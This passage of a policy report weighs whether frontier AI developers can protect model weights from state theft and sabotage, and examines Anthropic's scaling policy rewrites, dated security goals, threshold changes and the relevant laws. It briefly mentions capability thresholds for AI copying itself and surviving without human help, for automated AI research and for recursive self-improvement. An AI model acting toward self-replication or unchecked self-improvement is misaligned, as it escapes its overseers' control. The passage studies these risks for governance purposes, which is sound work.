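A commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures could achieve even 80 per cent, "short of just not creating the target". jbash thought RAND had left out many standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept its rules on isolation and supply chains. jbash had often seen organisations refuse a necessary measure, adopt a poor substitute and pretend it was equivalent. jbash argued that security strong enough to work would "basically shut them down", and companies without it would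 take the lead. jbash preferred preparing for the consequences of a theft, but doubted companies would do this either, since they would have to admit their defences were likely to fail.

RAND's views lie between these positions. In 2024, according to SecurityWeek, RAND considered it "currently not feasible" to protect models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers. But RAND is highly confident that its small secure site, with few connections and fixed software, could protect weights for five years. A research network constantly runs new code, and every added part may contain a flaw. Thiergart therefore thinks developers can reach SL5 only by making their systems radically simpler. jbash's pessimism is more convincing for a busy research network than for a small site that runs only finished models.

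The length of time also matters. Dean defines the highest level of weight security as a 95 per cent chance of stopping a top state's attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If a state made a fresh attempt every two months, each with the same chance of failure, the weights would survive two years with a probability of

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

To reach the forum's 80 per cent over two years, the developer would need about a 98.2 per cent chance of stopping each two-month attempt. Security could therefore meet Dean's definition but fall far short of "state-proof" in the forum's sense. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they would not be in practice, because attackers learn from their failures and defenders repair the flaws they find.

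### What imperfect security buys

Security that a state can eventually defeat may still prevent many thefts. By RAND's classification, which Dean reprints, leading state groups carry out more than 100 standard operations a year worldwide, but only a handful of operations get top priority. A developer that reaches SL4 can expect to stop most of the standard ones. To steal its weights, a state would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up another target.

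Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, uses an economic model to show that export controls and similar measures have the most effect on actors for whom an AI capability is barely worth its price. Sytsma does not study weight security, but the same reasoning applies. A higher cost of theft may deter a state with a moderate interest in a model, but a state that considers the model vital will pay it.

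Delaying theft is also valuable. If a rival would build an equivalent model by itself in eight months, stealing the weights on the first day saves it eight months, while stealing them after six months saves it two. Security that prevents theft for most of a model's useful life therefore provides much of its benefit, even if the weights are stolen later. The benefit is smaller if the intruder remains in the system, because the intruder can then steal each new model as soon as it exists.

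Sytsma expects controls on AI capabilities to weaken over time as better hardware and algorithms make those capabilities cheaper to reproduce. The time the controls provide is most useful if governments use it to build defences against the harm itself, such as controls on the materials someone would need to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

Preventing sabotage remains worthwhile even if a rival has already caught up and has little reason to steal. Thiergart points out that a hidden attack could make a developer's models perform slightly worse and waste its computing power for a long time before anyone noticed. Other countries with strong cyber forces might also attack, whatever China does. In Dean's scenario, American sabotage slows Chinese AI research by 40 per cent in December 2027, but this is a forecast and assumes that American AI is far better at hacking. In a poll of ten people,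 respondents thought American AI would have to handle hacking tasks roughly 10 to 50 times as long as Chinese AI could for sabotage to extend the US lead by a month within three months. Between equal rivals, sabotage by hacking may achieve less, although a disloyal employee or a poisoned dataset could still do serious damage.

Defences against theft and sabotage only partly overlap. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of weights but can't stop someone corrupting a model. Vetting staff and running only approved code help against both, so they are among the safest early investments, when a developer does not yet know which attack it will face.

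## Whether developers keep to their thresholds and dates

A security schedule protects a model only if the developer keeps to it even when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic is the best public test case because it has made promises based on both capability thresholds and dates. It relied mainly on thresholds from September 2023. In February 2026 it gave up much of that system and began publishing safety and security goals with dates.

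### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

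Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise, mainly because of competition. If a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet occurred but was likely enough to prepare for.

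Anthropic knew in 2023 that one company might be unable to build the safeguards its highest thresholds required, and it hoped governments would see the danger in time and help. Instead, governments moved slowly, and American policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Ambiguous test results also made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

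Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If admitting it costs a company $5 billion in delays, and being caught hiding it costs $20 billion in penalties and lost trust, a company that cares only about money will admit it only if the chance of being caught is above 25 per cent. Removing the delay means that a company loses little by being honest, but it also removes the protection that the delay was supposed to provide.

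### The company's plan and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what Anthropic thinks all frontier developers should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

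The recommendations no longer contain fixed lists of controls for future models. A developer should instead make a strong argument that its models will not cause catastrophic harm, even if they are stolen. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

For models that can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. For models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 but promises only that its protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3.

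The difference is greatest at the automated AI research threshold. Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4, along with controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from using its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of AI development and have AI search them for threats, assess its models' alignment, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish reports on all of this. The plan doesn't include a security level, so Anthropic could complete it and still be unable to stop a leading state-sponsored group.

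Williams and Freund say this weakens Anthropic's future security commitments, because the old policy required the company itself to reach roughly SL4 protection, which it called ASL-4. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless. The new one sets a lower standard, and Anthropic promises to go higher only if it has a clear lead or its rivals also have strong safeguards. It also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at comparable cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

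### Reaching the threshold in November 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires American companies to file a document describing their business and its risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold.

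Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because, under the policy, an expected doubling in the pace of progress counts as well as an observed one. The decision also fits Anthropic's estimate that AI able to do the work of large research teams might arrive in early 2027.

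Some outsiders thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by 15 July. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that it had.

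Readers can't check for themselves whether developers keep to their thresholds and dates. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk.

If the security reviews reported in December are right, Anthropic was still at least one security level below what it recommends for the whole industry at this threshold. It had based its decision on future models, so the exposure gap may not begin until those models exist, but that leaves little time to move up a level.

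The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to raise its security to any particular level, but the company delayed a release soon afterwards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

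A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had taken the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The delay shows that the company will sometimes do more than its policy requires. But the delay applies to releases, and a thief can steal a model before it is released.

### How the dated goals have fared

Anthropic publishes its dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and can change them. However, it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company can't achieve it. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, receive the full roadmap. The public version omits details that could help attackers or competitors.

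The table shows the goals most relevant to security, with their results up to early December 2026. The dates come from Anthropic and, for the jailbreak goal, from its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

| Goal | First date | Later date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of the isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Reported as broadly achieved on 19 October |
| Internal search for jailbreaks that does at least as well as outside testers | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
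| Central records of AI development, searched by AI | 1 January 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Company-wide hardening | 1 July 2027 | None | Not yet due; Anthropic added two areas in October |

Anthropic finished one of these goals 87 days before its original date and missed the original date for another. Ten days before the missed date, it postponed the deadline by 138 days, explaining that staff could do more good by speeding up the company-wide hardening. It reported the result 19 days after the new deadline without saying when it had finished. The reason for the delay is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was unable to finish on time, which is the kind of reason it said it would try to avoid.

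Anthropic set all the tests and graded itself. It applied the word "broadly" to a prototype that lacked matching physical security. The jailbreak goal had a clearer test, because Anthropic could compare its automated system with outside testers on the same questions, but that goal concerns misuse by customers and does not prevent theft. The company-wide hardening will be a much better test of whether Anthropic meets its dates, because it requires many departments to change how they work. Anthropic will have to judge whether it has completed a "strong majority" of the list.

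Some goals also end without being clearly met or missed. Anthropic had aimed to have a set of measures by 1 October for keeping its models in line with their constitution, the document that describes how they should behave. It retired the goal on 19 October, when it had done most of the work but had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. In May, it had decided not to set a new date for better data retention because it thought its internal processes would move the work forward well enough. A company can keep a good record of meeting its dates by not setting them for the work most likely to be late.

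Even so, the dates have made some failures visible. Anyone can see that the isolated environment was late, and Anthropic had to explain why. Under the old policy, outsiders could not have known whether the company's preparations for ASL-4 were late, because the policy set no date for them.

### How often the thresholds changed

Anthropic has revised its thresholds more often than its security dates, although it has also had them for longer. The main changes are:

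| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research. The ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically, only further tests and faster preparation |
| March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds one for helping state weapons programmes |
| February 2026 | Replaces both AI research thresholds with one: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
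| April 2026 | Clarifies that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing |

Anthropic changed its AI research threshold four times in the 21 months after introducing it. Not every change made the policy weaker. In May 2026, for example, it lowered the damage that a new weapon must be able to cause from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it, which makes the weapons threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to replace scarce experts, not just help a team significantly, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach.

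The February change is harder to defend. Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after reporting that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. The removal had little direct effect on security, since Anthropic's leading models already had ASL-3 protection. But crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that may contain some of the same analysis.

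Developers can also miss deadlines set within a threshold policy. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay was harmless and Anthropic disclosed it, but the company responded by extending the testing interval to six months.

This record doesn't show that companies keep to dates more reliably than to thresholds. The threshold system lasted 29 months and produced ASL-3, a larger upgrade than any dated goal has yet delivered. The roadmap is less than ten months old, and Anthropic chose goals that it thought it could achieve. Keeping to a threshold also depends partly on how fast models improve, which a company can't fully control, whereas meeting a date for a security project depends mostly on the company's own staff and budget.

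Cost and feasibility seem to affect whether a developer keeps a promise at least as much as whether it is tied to a capability threshold or a date. Anthropic kept its promise about ASL-3, which it could build alone at reasonable cost, and dropped the requirement for protection against states, which it thought it might be unable to meet alone. It met the date for an automated testing system and moved the date for a project that competed for scarce security staff. If that is right, setting a date for SL5 won't make a company deliver it.

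One company also can't represent the industry. OpenAI held back Astra for weeks after a threshold finding, and Google DeepMind has raised its security standard for misuse, so thresholds have had some effect at other developers. Anthropic's changes are easy to count because it publishes its old policies and the differences between them, and a company that published less would look more consistent even if it made as many changes.

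### The dispute over the new policy

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, is one of the sharpest critics of the rewrite. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy contains no meaningful commitments about releasing models and so rests entirely on trust. In his view, the old safety levels constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it broke its word. Now Anthropic has to make a strong argument, but it also decides whether the argument is strong, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it.

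Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to stop training. A company that has promised to pause if necessary has to plan for it, for example by deciding who can halt a training run and what to tell customers. Without the promise, Anthropic might not do this planning, and its managers might not consider a pause at all. The delay in November shows that they did consider holding back a release, but stopping training would be harder, and the delay is not evidence that Anthropic is ready to do that.

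Other critics draw conclusions about self-regulation in general. Mowshowitz cites Peter Wildeford's view that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not meet its own recommendations at least while it is in the lead. Another critic, aysja, thinks it has also failed if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause.

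Anthropic's defenders say the old policy was never as binding as people believed. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* points out that the company could always revise it, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also sees an advantage in Risk Reports that can't block a release, because their writers have less reason to play down a danger.

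Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would give it a reason to understate the risks it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more information. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

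They still see serious drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report in which a company admits high risk but justifies a release anyway will attract much less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report in two cases: when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information readers would need to assess the risk, and when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may stay private.

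The competition argument is a much better reason for refusing to promise a pause than for having no target level of security. If Anthropic stops training, a careless rival can overtake it, whereas better security keeps careless rivals from catching up by theft. Strong security does slow research, but a company that believes in staying ahead for the sake of safety has an unusually good reason to accept the delay.

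A company can also make promises that it can keep whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund suggest committing to a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. A spending commitment would suit slow security work, such as building a shielded data centre. Nobody can be sure when the data centre will be ready, but an auditor can easily check whether the company has spent the money.

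### What the law requires

Lawmakers could make it harder for developers to drop their security promises. California, New York and the European Union have rules that cover the security of frontier models, but none requires a particular RAND security level or sets a date for reaching one.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The developer decides how strong the protection should be, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold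 cost $5 billion, which is 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European rules are stricter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign it must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including outside non-state groups and insiders. Anthropic excluded some insiders from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Signatories may phase in the measures as their models become more capable, so the code works more like a capability trigger than a calendar. The European Commission enforces the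 Act and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks can lead them to make fewer promises, or to put the ambitious ones in another document, because they may be penalized for breaking them. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic calls its targets "goals" to avoid violating California's SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its scaling policy as voluntary. Missing a date in the roadmap would therefore probably not violate SB 53 by itself.

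Disclosure rules have already had some effect. Anthropic used a filing for investors, who can sue if such a document is misleading, to announce that it had met the automated research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page at the time. But a company can satisfy a disclosure rule by describing a weakness without fixing it.

Williams and Freund argue that if competition really prevents Anthropic from acting alone, the company should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more to push for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors without human involvement), and rules on the pace of frontier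 development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. With enough access, they could check security upgrades as they happen, so the public would not have to rely on the company's own assessments.

Amodei's speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Even 90 days is only half the six months the SL5 Task Force allows for activating a level that a developer has already prepared. A law could instead make the wait last until an outside examiner confirms that the model has the required security. Every developer under that law would have to meet the same standard, and a company that finished the security work early could resume sooner.
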